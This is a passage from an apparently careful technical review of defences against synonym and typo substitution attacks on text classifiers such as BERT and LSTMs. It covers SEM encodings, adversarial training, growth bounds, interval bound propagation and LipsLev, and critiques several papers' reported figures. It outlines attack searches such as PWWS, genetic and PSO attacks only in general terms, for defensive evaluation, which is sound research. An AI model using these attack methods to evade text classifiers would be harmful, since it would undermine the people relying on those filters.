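The third penalty preserves the original embeddings' information about words on neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with human judgements of similarity from 0.41 to 0.58, but many neighbours are still not synonyms. For example, the five nearest neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting include "London" and "BBC".

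Let Syn(w) be the words that SEM treats as synonyms of w. These are the k = 10 nearest words, or fewer if some of them are not within a straight-line distance of δ = 0.5. SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word w:

1. If w already has a code, skip it.
2. If any words in Syn(w) have codes, give w the code of the nearest one.
3. If none of them has a code, make w itself a new code.
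4. Give w's code to every word in Syn(w) that does not have one yet.

Once a word has a code, it keeps it. The developer then trains the classifier on encoded text, as with the typo encodings.

Wang and colleagues chose k and δ by testing a range of values on IMDB film reviews. Accuracy under attack peaked at δ = 0.5. At lower values of δ, some synonyms had different codes, and at higher values, words that were not close synonyms began to share a code.

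### Why the order of the words matters

Suppose "nice" and "pleasant" are on each other's lists, as are "pleasant" and "amusing", and "amusing" and "funny", with no other links. The table shows the codes SEM assigns for two orders that differ only in the positions of "funny" and "amusing".

| Order of visits | nice | pleasant | amusing | funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice, funny, pleasant, amusing | nice | nice | funny | funny |
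| nice, amusing, pleasant, funny | nice | nice | nice | nice |

In both orders, "nice" becomes the code for itself and "pleasant". In the first order, "funny" comes next. Its only synonym, "amusing", has no code yet, so "funny" becomes a second code, for itself and "amusing". In the second order, "amusing" comes next. Its synonym "pleasant" already has the code "nice", so "amusing" and "funny" get that code too. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 give two clusters and 18 give one.

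Wang and colleagues compared visiting the words by frequency with visiting them in random order on IMDB. Random order hardly changed accuracy on unaltered reviews, but it gave much weaker protection against attacks. Ordering only the 400 most frequent words was enough for BERT, and ordering the first 5,000 was enough for the other networks.

The algorithm suggests an explanation. When a word becomes a new code in step 3, none of its listed synonyms has a code yet, so they all get the new one in step 4. The attacker can replace that word with any synonym on its list without changing the classifier's input. Visiting frequent words first gives this protection to more of the words in ordinary text. In the first row of the table, "nice" and "funny" each have one reachable code, while "pleasant" and "amusing" each have two.

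### Synonyms that end up with different codes

Wang and colleagues say they aim to give a text and all its neighbours, the versions with synonyms substituted, the same code. They write this as E(x′) = x for every neighbour x′ of x, where E is the encoder. This cannot hold for every text, because x′ is also a neighbour of itself, so E(x′) would have to equal both x′ and x. The weaker requirement that x and x′ have the same code is possible, but SEM does not ensure it.

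The first row of the table is a counterexample. An attacker can change "a very amusing film" to "a very pleasant film", and the classifier then receives "a very nice film" instead of "a very funny film". It may well label both positive, but the encoding doesn't guarantee this.

The underlying problem is that closeness is not transitive. Suppose words within 0.5 of each other count as synonyms, and three words lie on a line at positions 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle word is a synonym of both others, but the outer two are 0.8 apart, so they are not synonyms of each other. The middle word can share a code with both its synonyms only if all three words have the same code.

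The limit of ten synonyms per word can also make the lists one-sided. Suppose "droll" is a rare word with "funny" and "odd" on its list, but each of those has ten closer neighbours, so neither lists "droll". If "funny" and "odd" have both become codes by the time SEM reaches "droll", "droll" takes the code of whichever is nearer, say "funny". An attacker can then change the code by replacing "droll" with "odd". One-sided lists can therefore split even a chain of three words between codes, which cannot happen when the lists are symmetric.

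Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, similarly criticise SEM because it may map an altered text to either side of the classifier's decision boundary, so the defence may fail. Instead of using fixed codes, they substitute random synonyms in both training and use.

SEM alone is therefore an empirical defence. The three attacks tested did much less damage to classifiers that used it, but an attack with a stronger search might do more.

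### Checking every reachable code

One way to obtain a guarantee is to keep SEM's clusters and check every code that an attacker can reach. This exhaustive check works without retraining because a classifier with SEM has the same form as one with a typo encoding, f(x) = g(α(x)).

The attacker can replace each word w with any word in Syn(w) or leave it alone. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also defines the attacker's options by number of neighbours and distance in the counter-fitted space. With k = 10 neighbours, finding a word's reachable codes takes at most 11 lookups. The evaluator runs g on every combination of the words' reachable codes and counts the text as robust if every label is correct. Averaging over the test set gives the exact robust accuracy, even though some synonyms have different codes.

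Long texts have too many combinations of synonyms to test them all. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, counted the possible substitutions under a fairly strict definition of a synonym. Their SST-2 sentences averaged 8.9 words, of which 2.7 were replaceable. This gave about 28 altered versions, few enough to run a classifier on every one without any encoding. Their IMDB reviews averaged 242 words, of which 97 were replaceable, which gave about 2 × 10⁶⁴ versions.

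For a review of that length, almost all the replaceable words can have only one code each. To stay within the limit of 10,000 codes that Jones and colleagues set, at most 13 of the 97 words can have two.

Whether a substitution makes sense often depends on context. Ivgi and Berant give the example of "like", which has "similar" as a synonym except when it is a verb. They therefore exclude replacements that change the part of speech or make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. Like Jia and colleagues, they judge each replacement in the original sentence, so the exact check still works, but the evaluator has to work out the options for each sentence instead of once for each word. In "I like this film", for example, the options would not include the code of "similar".

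One-sided lists matter more for a user who receives a text that may already be altered and must check every possible original. If the text contains "odd", the original word may have been "droll", because "odd" is on the list for "droll" even though "droll" is not on the list for "odd".

No one appears to have published the exact robust accuracy of a synonym encoding. Computing it would be simple for short texts, and for long ones the attempt would at least show how many reviews have few enough codes to check. Without that figure, nobody knows how much of SEM's accuracy under attack would remain after an exhaustive search.

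### Merging whole components

The other way to get a guarantee is to change the clusters so that each word has only one reachable code. This requires each connected component to be a single cluster in the graph that links two words if either is on the other's list, by the same argument as for typos. Robust accuracy then equals standard accuracy.

In the example with four words, this means putting "nice", "pleasant", "amusing" and "funny" together. Suppose they make up 50%, 12%, 8% and 30% of these words' occurrences. With SEM's two clusters, Stab is −1.20 and Fid is −0.32. With one cluster, Stab rises to its maximum of −1, but Fid falls to −0.64. Fid probably overestimates the loss in both cases, since it ignores meaning. But the larger cluster does lose information, since a classifier can no longer distinguish a funny film from a nice one.

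Longer chains can join words with very different meanings. The words in a typo component all share their first and last letters, but a synonym component has no such restriction. Counter-fitting keeps most antonyms off each other's lists, but they can still end up in the same component. Two unit vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart, and three links of just under 0.5 can cover that distance. Two intermediate words can therefore be enough to give a word and its opposite the same code.

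Component sizes for SEM's synonym lists also appear to be unpublished, but *SAFER* provides indirect evidence from a similar graph. It classifies by majority vote over randomly altered texts, and draws each word's replacements from the K nearest words in its connected component, or from the whole component if that has fewer than K words. When K rose from 250 to 1,000, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 84.83% to 67.54%. Raising K changes nothing for components of 250 words or fewer, so some components must be larger and contain words common enough to affect many reviews.

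The 17-point drop also suggests that words in such components differ in ways that matter for sentiment. However, a classifier trained on one fixed code per component would not be exposed to random replacements and might lose less accuracy. SEM's components may also be smaller, because *SAFER* links words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows distances up to 0.63 between unit vectors, compared with 0.5 in SEM.

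Thesauruses connect words even more densely. The survey *Complex networks and human language* describes a network of 30,244 words from the Moby thesaurus in which two words are 3.16 steps apart on average. An encoding that merged all connected words in such a network would leave the classifier with almost no information.

### Words with several senses

Many of these chains run through words with more than one meaning. Ordinary word embeddings, including the counter-fitted ones, have a single vector for each spelling. Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, explain the consequence with the word "plant", whose vector is roughly an average over its uses in biology and industry. By the triangle inequality,

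distance(pollen, refinery) ≤ distance(pollen, plant) + distance(plant, refinery)

If "pollen" and "refinery" are both close to "plant", they cannot be far from each other. *PolyLM* (2021) gives the example of "left" and "wrong", which end up too close because each is similar to a different sense of "right".

Synonym lists written by people have the same problem if they ignore senses. WordNet, a database of English words, lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense. *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context* (2007) shows how shared words connect two such sets. If the sets are {a, b, c, d} and {a, c, e}, a path leads from d through a to e, although d and e have different meanings. *Global Organization of the Lexicon* found that adding words with several senses to WordNet's hierarchy of meanings shortened the paths between meanings about as much as adding random links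 would.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) discusses the sentence "I highly recommend it". In this sentence, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its WordNet synonym is "commend". In its other sense, to push for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". An encoding that gives "recommend" the same code as all its synonyms must also give "commend" the same code as "urge" and "advocate", so a classifier can no longer distinguish "commend" from the other two by spelling. The two senses of "recommend" are no harder to tell apart than before, because they already shared a spelling and a network such as BERT can use the surrounding words.

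Such mismatches are common in counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee took words that an attack had replaced in news articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each. On average, only 1.23 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms, and 1.01 of those matched a different sense of the word from the one used in the article.

An encoding could avoid this by giving each sense its own code, but it would then have to identify the sense from context. Neelakantan and colleagues do this using up to five words on each side. The exact check would have the same problem as it does with spelling correctors that use context. If each of the 11 words in that window had 11 options, finding the reachable codes of a single word could take 11¹¹ lookups, or about 285 billion.

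Wang and colleagues acknowledge that words in a cluster may not be synonyms in every context. To test whether this matters, they took AG's News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics, and replaced a random 10% of the words with arbitrary words from the dictionary. The accuracy of a convolutional network with ordinary training fell by only 2.4 points, and they conclude that such errors do not significantly affect SEM.

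This is weak evidence about word senses. An article about sport usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so losing a tenth of them at random does little harm. An encoding changes the same words every time, which may include the ones a particular task depends on. In other respects the test was harsher than SEM, because it replaced words with arbitrary ones instead of near-synonyms and the network had not trained on altered text.

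Accuracy on unaltered text is more direct evidence. Across four types of network and three datasets, SEM lowered it by between 0.5 and 2.8 points, so its clusters seem to preserve most of what these tasks require. But all three tasks involved identifying the sentiment or topic of a whole text. The experiments did not include tasks such as MNLI, where a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another, and where the typo encodings of Jones and colleagues lost the most accuracy. The figures also apply only to SEM's clusters, and merging whole components to obtain a guarantee would probably lower accuracy further.

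## How do synonym encodings compare with adversarial training under attack?

SEM has no guarantee, so the evidence for it is how accurately classifiers that use it perform under attack. The usual alternative is adversarial training, here with synonym substitutions instead of typos. Tests of both methods measure attack accuracy, not robust accuracy.

### Attacks and training methods

Four searches for damaging synonyms are common in these tests:

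- The greedy attack repeatedly makes the one substitution that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
- The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts, mutates them by inserting damaging synonyms, and produces new texts by taking each word from one of two parents.
- The saliency-weighted attack, PWWS, ranks words by how much confidence falls when the word is missing and how much its best synonym lowers confidence, then replaces words in that order.
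- Particle swarm optimization (PSO) moves a group of altered texts step by step towards the most damaging versions found so far.

The simplest form of adversarial training adds altered texts found by such a search to the training data. The searches are slow because they query the classifier many times per text. For their comparison with SEM, Wang and colleagues therefore used PWWS to generate altered texts for only 10% of the training set, then retrained the network on the enlarged set.

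*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack that is about 20 times faster than earlier text attacks. It uses the network's gradient to estimate which synonym would most increase the network's error, so a developer can keep attacking the current network throughout training. The paper's training method, ATFL, also penalizes the network for scoring a text and its altered version differently.

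Another form of adversarial training mixes word vectors instead of choosing between words. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduced Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which replaces the vector of a word u₀ with a mixture of its own vector and those of its synonyms u₁, …, u_m:

v̂ = a₀v(u₀) + a₁v(u₁) + … + a_m v(u_m), with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and a₀ + … + a_m = 1

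The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of these vectors. The weights can change gradually, so gradients can guide the search for the most damaging mixture. "Sparse" means that ASCC favours mixtures with only a few large weights, which are closer to real words.

Earlier methods used a ball or a box around the word's vector, which may miss some synonyms or include many other points. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0) and its only synonym has (1, 1). The convex hull is the line segment between them, while the smallest axis-aligned box is a square, which also includes any unrelated words at (1, 0) or (0, 1). A network that was correct on every combination of points from the words' hulls would be correct on every combination of synonyms. But ASCC only searches for points that the network gets wrong and can't prove that none remain, so it gives no guarantee either.

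### SEM's own tests

From each dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives their results for IMDB film reviews as percentages. A BiLSTM is a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, updating an internal memory as it goes.

| Network | Defence | Unaltered | Greedy | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
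| BiLSTM | none | 88.2 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| BiLSTM | adversarial training | 90.3 | 20.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| BiLSTM | SEM | 87.6 | 73.1 | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| BERT | none | 92.3 | 24.5 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| BERT | adversarial training | 92.5 | 34.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| BERT | SEM | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

Under attack, BERT's accuracy barely fell with SEM, but it fell to between 34.4% and 57.4% with adversarial training. The difference was smaller on AG's News, where BERT scored 88.5% under all three attacks with SEM and between 71.5% and 78.0% with adversarial training.

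This was a weak form of adversarial training, though. The retrained network had been trained on few altered texts, and a new search could look for substitutions it had not learned to handle. In a second experiment on AG's News, Wang and colleagues took texts altered to fool ordinary BERT and gave them to the defended versions. BERT with adversarial training classified 94.0% to 95.5% of these correctly, compared with 90.0% to 90.5% for BERT with SEM. Its accuracy dropped to the 70s only when the search targeted the retrained network.

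It's also unclear what some of these percentages are shares of. All the attack results on AG's News are multiples of 0.5%, as shares of 200 texts must be, but most of those on IMDB are not. For the BiLSTM with ordinary or adversarial training, each IMDB result equals the accuracy on unaltered reviews times a whole number of 200ths. For example, 20.8% is 90.3% × 46/200. These results therefore seem to be shares of all reviews, including those the network misclassifies without an attack, while the AG's News results seem to be shares of correctly classified articles only. SEM's IMDB results do not consistently fit either pattern.

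### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Three of SEM's four authors tested it again in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, this time on 1,000 random test texts per dataset, whether or not the network classified them correctly. The attacks were PWWS, the genetic attack, PSO and one that uses only the predicted label. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks. Yelp-5 contains reviews rated one to five stars, and Yahoo! Answers contains texts on ten topics.

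| Test | SEM | ASCC | ATFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 86.8 → 61.9 | 84.3 → 74.2 | 85.1 → 72.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 89.9 → 69.2 | 81.3 → 63.1 | – |
| Yelp-5, BiLSTM | 61.9 → 33.7 | 59.9 → 48.5 | 62.4 → 46.9 |
| Yelp-5, BERT | 63.7 → 36.9 | 63.4 → 49.5 | – |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 72.3 → 55.4 | 70.7 → 61.7 | 73.6 → 60.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 75.6 → 61.9 | 75.2 → 66.4 | – |

ASCC withstood the attacks better than SEM in five of the six tests. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where ASCC also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 81.3%. ATFL beat SEM in all three of its tests. So SEM's large advantage over adversarial training in its original tests seems to come mostly from the weakness of the version used for comparison.

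SEM's results were also much lower than before. Under PWWS, accuracy on IMDB fell from 76.1% to 61.9% for the BiLSTM and from 89.3% to 72.3% for BERT. Sampling error is about 3 points for a sample of 200, which is too small to explain these drops. The 2022 paper attributes them to the attacker being able to use eight synonyms for each word instead of four.

This makes sense because SEM favours a word's nearest neighbours when it assigns codes. The four nearest words often share the original word's code, so an attacker limited to them often can't change the model's input. The next four are probably more likely to have a different code. The researchers also defined a word's synonyms as its eight nearest neighbours throughout, so they may have built SEM's codes from eight neighbours instead of ten, which would leave more synonyms with different codes.

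There is evidence that the first attacks on BERT were weak. Without a defence, BERT kept 40.7% accuracy under the genetic attack in the original tests but only 8.1% in the later ones, while the undefended BiLSTM was close to zero both times. SEM's codes don't depend on the network, so the attacker had the same codes available against BERT as against the BiLSTM, which lost up to 16 points. The near-perfect 89.3% is therefore probably partly due to the weak attack on BERT.

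SEM's remaining advantage is faster training. One pass through the IMDB training data took BERT 11 minutes with or without SEM, and 100 minutes with ASCC. One pass through the 1.4 million training texts of Yahoo! Answers took about 6 hours with SEM and 42 hours with ASCC.

The 2022 paper also proposes Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), a softer version of the same idea that moves the vectors of synonyms closer together during training and those of randomly chosen words further apart. On IMDB, BERT with FTML scored 91.3% on unaltered reviews and at least 80.0% under attack, better than SEM on both. One reason may be that SEM has to put a word with several senses in a single cluster. For example, it puts "substantial" in one group of synonyms and loses the link to another. After training with FTML, the vector for "substantial" was almost identical to those of the first group (average distance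 0.0004), but also closer to the second (3.85) than to an unrelated group (6.69).

With FTML, synonyms still have slightly different vectors, so an evaluator cannot reduce the altered texts to a short list of codes. There is also no proof that the remaining differences are harmless.

### Limiting how sensitive the network is

A network whose output changes slowly with its input should be harder to attack, whichever synonyms the attacker tries. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use this idea to train networks without generating any altered texts. Let x be the numbers in a text's word vectors, δ the change that a substitution makes to them, and Fᵢ the i-th output of the layer that processes them. A growth bound matrix (GBM) contains a number M_ij for each output i and input j, chosen so that the derivative of Fᵢ with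 respect to xⱼ is never larger than M_ij in absolute value. Then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|

Training adds the sum of all M_ij to the usual loss, with a weight that balances robustness against accuracy. On IMDB, this cut the sum from 96.50 to 45.33 for a BiLSTM. Training took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation.

Bouri and colleagues add a limit on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Their smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) contains a limit T_ijk for each output i and each pair of inputs j and k. The new bound is

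|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ,ₖ T_ijk |δⱼ| |δₖ|

S-GBT is described as giving tighter certified robustness. But its first sum is already a valid bound and its second sum is never negative, so for the same network the S-GBT bound can't be tighter than the GBM bound. A limit on curvature would help if the first sum used the actual derivatives at x instead of their largest possible values. Take a single input with M = 2, T = 1 and δ = 0.5. The GBM bound is 1 and the S-GBT bound is 1.125. If the derivative at x is only 0.2, a bound using it would be 0.2 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.225. This requires a smooth network, which rules out the convolutional network in these experiments, because it keeps the largest of several values and its slope can jump when a different value becomes the largest.

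Penalizing curvature may still produce a more robust network, even if the bound doesn't improve. That is a question for experiments.

### Attack results described as certified

The S-GBT paper describes some accuracies under attack as certified. Its abstract claims an improvement in certified robust accuracy of up to 23.4%, and its introduction gives a certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures come from tests against the PSO attack, where a convolutional network scored 90.7%, 23.4 points more than the 67.3% for GBM. Bouri and Saoud also call 84.3% on IMDB certified, but it is a BiLSTM's accuracy against PSO.

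Neither paper reports the number of texts for which its bound proves that the correct label keeps the highest score. For the BiLSTM, both papers also compute their bounds only for the last step in each reading direction. Changes to earlier words affect that step through the network's memory, so a proof for the whole text would also have to bound the changes in memory.

The methods' scores are also hard to compare because they appear to be percentages of different sets of texts. Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. This explains how a convolutional network with 79.4% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews could score 92.3% under PSO. Their figures for SEM, ASCC and ATFL match the 2022 results to the decimal and so appear to be copied from them, but the 2022 results are percentages of all texts. The GBM figures also match those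 of Bouri and Saoud, who describe their sample as 1,000 random test texts.

Multiplying S-GBT's results by its accuracy on unaltered text puts them on the same basis. On Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so its result of 90.7% becomes 57.4%. The next table shows the same calculation for PWWS.

| Test | SEM | ASCC | GBM | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
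|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 62.2 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 61.9 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 53.8 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 57.0 | 61.7 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 58.4 |

S-GBT still does better than SEM here, but it does worse than ASCC on Yahoo! Answers. It also trails GBM by 0.7 to 12.5 points in all twelve combinations of network, dataset and attack. This assumes the GBM results are shares of all texts. If they too covered only correctly classified texts, S-GBT would be ahead everywhere except with the convolutional network on IMDB.

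The paper's reported gains don't always match its results either. Under PWWS, the convolutional network's reported gain over GBM is 5.7 points on IMDB and 15.8 on Yahoo! Answers, but the reported accuracies differ by 4.0 and 22.4 points. Both reported gains would be right if S-GBT had scored 82.0%, so they may be left over from an earlier version.

The attacks may also have differed. In the 2022 tests, all the attacks drew substitutes from the same eight nearest neighbours, and on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers each defended BiLSTM or convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS was within two points of its accuracy under PSO. According to Bouri and Saoud, their PWWS attack took synonyms from WordNet, while PSO used another database, HowNet. On IMDB, their networks scored about 8 points higher against PSO than against PWWS. PSO may have had less damaging words available, in which case GBM's best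 results are not comparable with those of SEM or ASCC.

In Bouri and Saoud's most striking result, BERT with GBM scored 90.6% on IMDB under TextFooler, an attack that also uses counter-fitted neighbours. Ordinary BERT scored 10.3% and ASCC scored 19.4%. However, they derive the matrix for other types of network and use BERT only as a fixed layer that supplies the word vectors. The bound therefore starts from BERT's output, and it gives no guarantee for the text itself without a limit on how much a synonym can change that output.

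### Defences without synonym lists

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared defences for BERT and two later networks of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Its benchmark extends *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which compared defences under the same attacks on two datasets. The new benchmark covers six datasets, including sentiment, paraphrase, inference and common-sense questions, and uses every available test example instead of a small sample. It does not test ASCC or SEM. Wang and Lin focus on defences that need no synonym list, because a defender may not know which words an attacker will use.

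On SST-2, adversarial training that perturbs word vectors without regard to synonyms hardly helped against TextFooler. The attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6%. With three methods of this kind, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, accuracy under attack was still only 8.6% to 10.7%, and the results for RoBERTa and DeBERTa were similar. Training RoBERTa this way took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long as ordinary training. The gains were probably small because slight shifts in a vector do not correspond to actual synonyms. ASCC tries to solve this problem with convex hulls.

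The best results came from training-time temperature scaling, a much simpler change that discourages overconfidence by dividing the network's label scores by 10 during training before turning them into probabilities. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it raised accuracy to 41.6% for BERT, 45.6% for RoBERTa and 55.0% for DeBERTa, with almost no loss on unaltered text and only about 10% more training time. Wang and Lin's own variant adds to the divisor half the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. It scored 1 to 3 points higher, but some of that difference may be chance, since with two labels the divisor only varies between 10 and 10.5.

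Some of the improvement may also come from misleading the attack's search. TextFooler and TextBugger, the benchmark's other attack, choose substitutions based on how the predicted probabilities change. Wang and Lin acknowledge that a network with badly calibrated probabilities can appear robust because those probabilities barely respond to substitutions, which gives the search little to guide it. They say temperature scaling corrects this, but changing how a network is trained to produce probabilities could cause the same problem. An attack that uses only the predicted label, like the one in the 2022 tests of SEM, would help to distinguish real robustness from a misled search.

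## How do other methods of certification compare with encodings?

SEM and adversarial training don't rule out the possibility that a better search would find more damaging synonyms. Only a guarantee can do that, and one way to get it is to give all words in a connected component of synonyms the same code. Jia and colleagues examined this option for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One component contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a classifier of film reviews would receive the same input for praise and criticism. They therefore kept the words distinct and instead bounded the network's output over all combinations of synonyms.

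### Carrying limits through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a certification method from image classification. For every number the network computes, IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit that hold for all altered versions of the sentence.

At the input, these limits come from the word vectors. Let v(w)ⱼ be coordinate j of the vector of word w. For the word at position i, the limits are

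lᵢⱼ = min over w̃ ∈ B(xᵢ) of v(w̃)ⱼ

uᵢⱼ = max over w̃ ∈ B(xᵢ) of v(w̃)ⱼ

Together they describe the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of the word and all its synonyms.

Most of a network's work consists of affine steps, which multiply the inputs by fixed weights and add a constant: t = a₁z₁ + … + a_m z_m + b. To make t as large as possible, take the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The reverse choice makes t as small as possible:

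upper limit of t = Σ (aⱼ > 0) aⱼuⱼ + Σ (aⱼ < 0) aⱼlⱼ + b

lower limit of t = Σ (aⱼ > 0) aⱼlⱼ + Σ (aⱼ < 0) aⱼuⱼ + b

Many networks follow such a step with the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This function never decreases as t grows, so the new limits are max(0, l) and max(0, u).

For example, let t = 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 1, with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ between 1 and 2. The upper limit is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 1 = 0 and the lower limit is 2 × 0 − 3 × 2 + 1 = −5. After the ReLU, both limits are 0, so no choice of synonyms can affect this part of the network.

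Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. These rules extend IBP to LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word) and to attention, the mechanism on which BERT is built. A sentence is certified if the lower limit of the correct label's score is above the upper limits of all the other labels' scores. Certifying 1,000 film reviews took 5 seconds for a convolutional network, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

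### Why the limits can be too wide

A box usually contains many points that do not correspond to any word. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 1) and its only synonym has (1, 0). Each vector's coordinates add up to 1, but the box around them also contains (1, 1), whose coordinates add up to 2.

Now let the network compute h = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) and a score of 1.5 − h, where a positive score means the correct label. For both words, h is 1 and the score is 0.5, so the network is robust. But IBP only bounds h between 0 and 2, and the score between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot certify the sentence.

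An exact check over codes always avoids this error, since it runs the classifier only on inputs that the attacker can produce. With IBP, the error can also grow from layer to layer, because each step treats its inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, if two numbers both equal z₁, and z₁ is between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the affine rule gives it a range of −1 to 1.

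For networks with ordinary training, the limits are almost useless. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for such a convolutional network. They therefore included the limits in training. Let loss(x) measure the network's error on the original text and U(x) be IBP's upper limit on that error over all altered versions. Training minimizes

(1 − κ) loss(x) + κ U(x)

with κ between 0 and 1. They began with small boxes and gradually expanded them to full size, because starting at full size reduced certified accuracy by 5 points. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that the boxes could fit the synonyms more closely. Without this, certified accuracy on the development set never exceeded 52.2%.

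This training produced the network described earlier, which had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an attack accuracy of 75.0%. So IBP's limits can be tight if the network is trained to make them tight. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% even on its training reviews, which suggests that the training objective prevented it from fitting the data well. Training also took two to four times as long.

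Depth makes this harder. An LSTM, which passes information through a long chain of steps, had a certified accuracy of 63.0%. *SAFER* notes that IBP also needs word vectors as input, so it does not apply to models that read characters or word fragments. IBP cannot build a box around inputs of varying length, so it cannot cover typos that change how BERT splits a word.

### Moving synonyms closer together

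Smaller boxes give tighter limits, so *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains word vectors to move synonyms closer together and other words further apart. Combined with IBP training, this raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%.

Suppose training moves the two vectors in the example above to (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The sum of the coordinates is now between 0.8 and 1.2 anywhere in the box, so the score is between 0.3 and 0.7, and IBP certifies the sentence.

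If the two vectors were identical, the box would shrink to a point and the two words would in effect share a code. A perfectly stable encoding must give every word in a chain of synonyms the same code, whereas IBP only needs each word's vector to be close to the next. Suppose 21 words form a chain in which each vector is 0.1 from the next. An attacker who replaces a word with its neighbour moves the vector by 0.1, but the two ends of the chain can be 2 apart, so a network can ignore the small step and still distinguish the ends. With perfectly stable codes, it could not distinguish any of the 21 words. This gives IBP an advantage for synonyms, since "good" and "bad" belong to the same component.

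### Limiting the effect of one character edit

IBP has more difficulty with typos. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) that a box allowing any character at any position contains every text of the same length. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoided this when they applied IBP to networks that read single characters, in a 2019 study of typos in film reviews. They ran the first layers on each version of the text with one substitution, drew a box around the results at a later layer, and enlarged it to cover more substitutions.

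That was practical because only neighbouring keys could replace a letter, which gave at most 206 such texts per SST-2 review. The maximum rises to 33,742 if the attacker may insert, delete or substitute any character. Enlarging the box also doesn't work with these edits, so IBP covers only one edit and takes about as long as checking every version.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limit how much a single edit can change the network's scores. Their method, LipsLev, uses the Levenshtein distance d(x, x̃), the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn x into x̃. Let m(x) be the margin, the correct label's score minus that of another label. LipsLev finds a number G such that

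|m(x) − m(x̃)| ≤ G × d(x, x̃)

for every pair of texts. If m(x) is 2.5 and G is 1, the margin is at least 0.5 after two edits, so the label stays the same. After three edits it could be −0.5, so the certificate covers two.

For a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small window along the text, G is the product of three numbers. The first is the most that an edit can change the sequence of character vectors, which is the larger of the longest vector's length and the largest distance between two vectors. The second limits how much the convolutional layer can magnify this change, and the third limits how much the resulting change can affect the difference between two labels' scores. The growth bounds of Bouri and colleagues work similarly for changes in word vectors, but LipsLev's limit applies to edits of the text itself, including those that change its length.

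In an ordinary network, G is too large to be useful, so the researchers divide the output of each layer by its limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The table shows the results on AG-News as percentages, averaged over three networks, each tested on 1,000 articles. Accuracy on unaltered articles was 74.80%.

| Edits | Attack accuracy | Correct on every version | Certified by IBP | Certified by LipsLev |
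|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| Two | 46.47 | too many to check | not possible | 13.93 |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second to certify an article, while checking every version with one edit took 29 seconds. The exhaustive check showed that for 23% of the articles, the network was robust to any single edit but LipsLev could not prove it. Checking every version is therefore the better choice when half a minute per text is acceptable.

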